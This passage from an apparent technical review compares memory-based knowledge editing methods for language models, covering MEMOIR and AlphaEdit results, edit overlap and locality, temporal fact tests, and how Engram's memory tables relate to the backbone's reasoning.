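| AlphaEdit, 1,000 | 84 | 77 | 56 |
| MEMOIR, 15,000 | 87 | 78 | 98 |
| AlphaEdit, 15,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without the matching step, locality falls to 68%. MEMOIR's edits are local mainly because the memory is off for most unrelated prompts, and much less because the edits are stored in separate parts of the memory. The edits overlap heavily. Each uses 4,096 of 14,336 columns, so two edits would share about 1,170 columns by chance, and after 1,000 edits the average column is used by 286 of them. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that success on the first 100 edits was still close to 90% after all 1,000.

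Choosing when a stored fact applies can be harder than storing it. *Engram Injection* (2026) describes a memory for facts with dates, built from units that an engineer can remove one at a time. The model got none of 62 pairs of questions right in a test of whether it used the version of a fact that was valid at a given time. A system that looked up the facts in stored text got all 62 right.

Adding a memory after training does not show where the model stored its original knowledge. Removing MEMOIR's memory restores the original model exactly, whereas removing Engram's takes away knowledge that the backbone never had to learn. An added memory is therefore suitable for corrections that someone may want to undo, but not for removing dangerous knowledge, because the old answers remain in the backbone. EngramEdit works through a memory that was part of the model from the start, but it has the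 same limitation because it leaves the original tables in place.

### What the memory localises and what the backbone does

Engram's memory localises what a model associates with a short sequence of words, most clearly a name or a set phrase. The backbone still has to determine which property of the named thing a question is about, recognise the thing from descriptions that omit its name, and combine facts. Someone editing the model can therefore find the entries for "Eiffel Tower" from the design alone, but cannot find an entry that contains only the tower's location.

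The memory also does more than store facts, so the boundary between it and the backbone does not cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, adding the memory raised scores by 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, two tests of factual recall, but by 5.0 points on BBH, a test of reasoning. They suggest that the tables save the early layers from piecing together familiar names, which leaves more layers for other work. In support of this, they found that activations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without a memory.

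It is also uncertain how well EngramEdit would work on Engram itself. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, changes to the entries add up. In Engram, changing an entry also changes the gate, which might close and block the edit in some contexts. Cai and colleagues derive a version of their method for gated memories, but all their experiments use LongCat-Flash-Lite.
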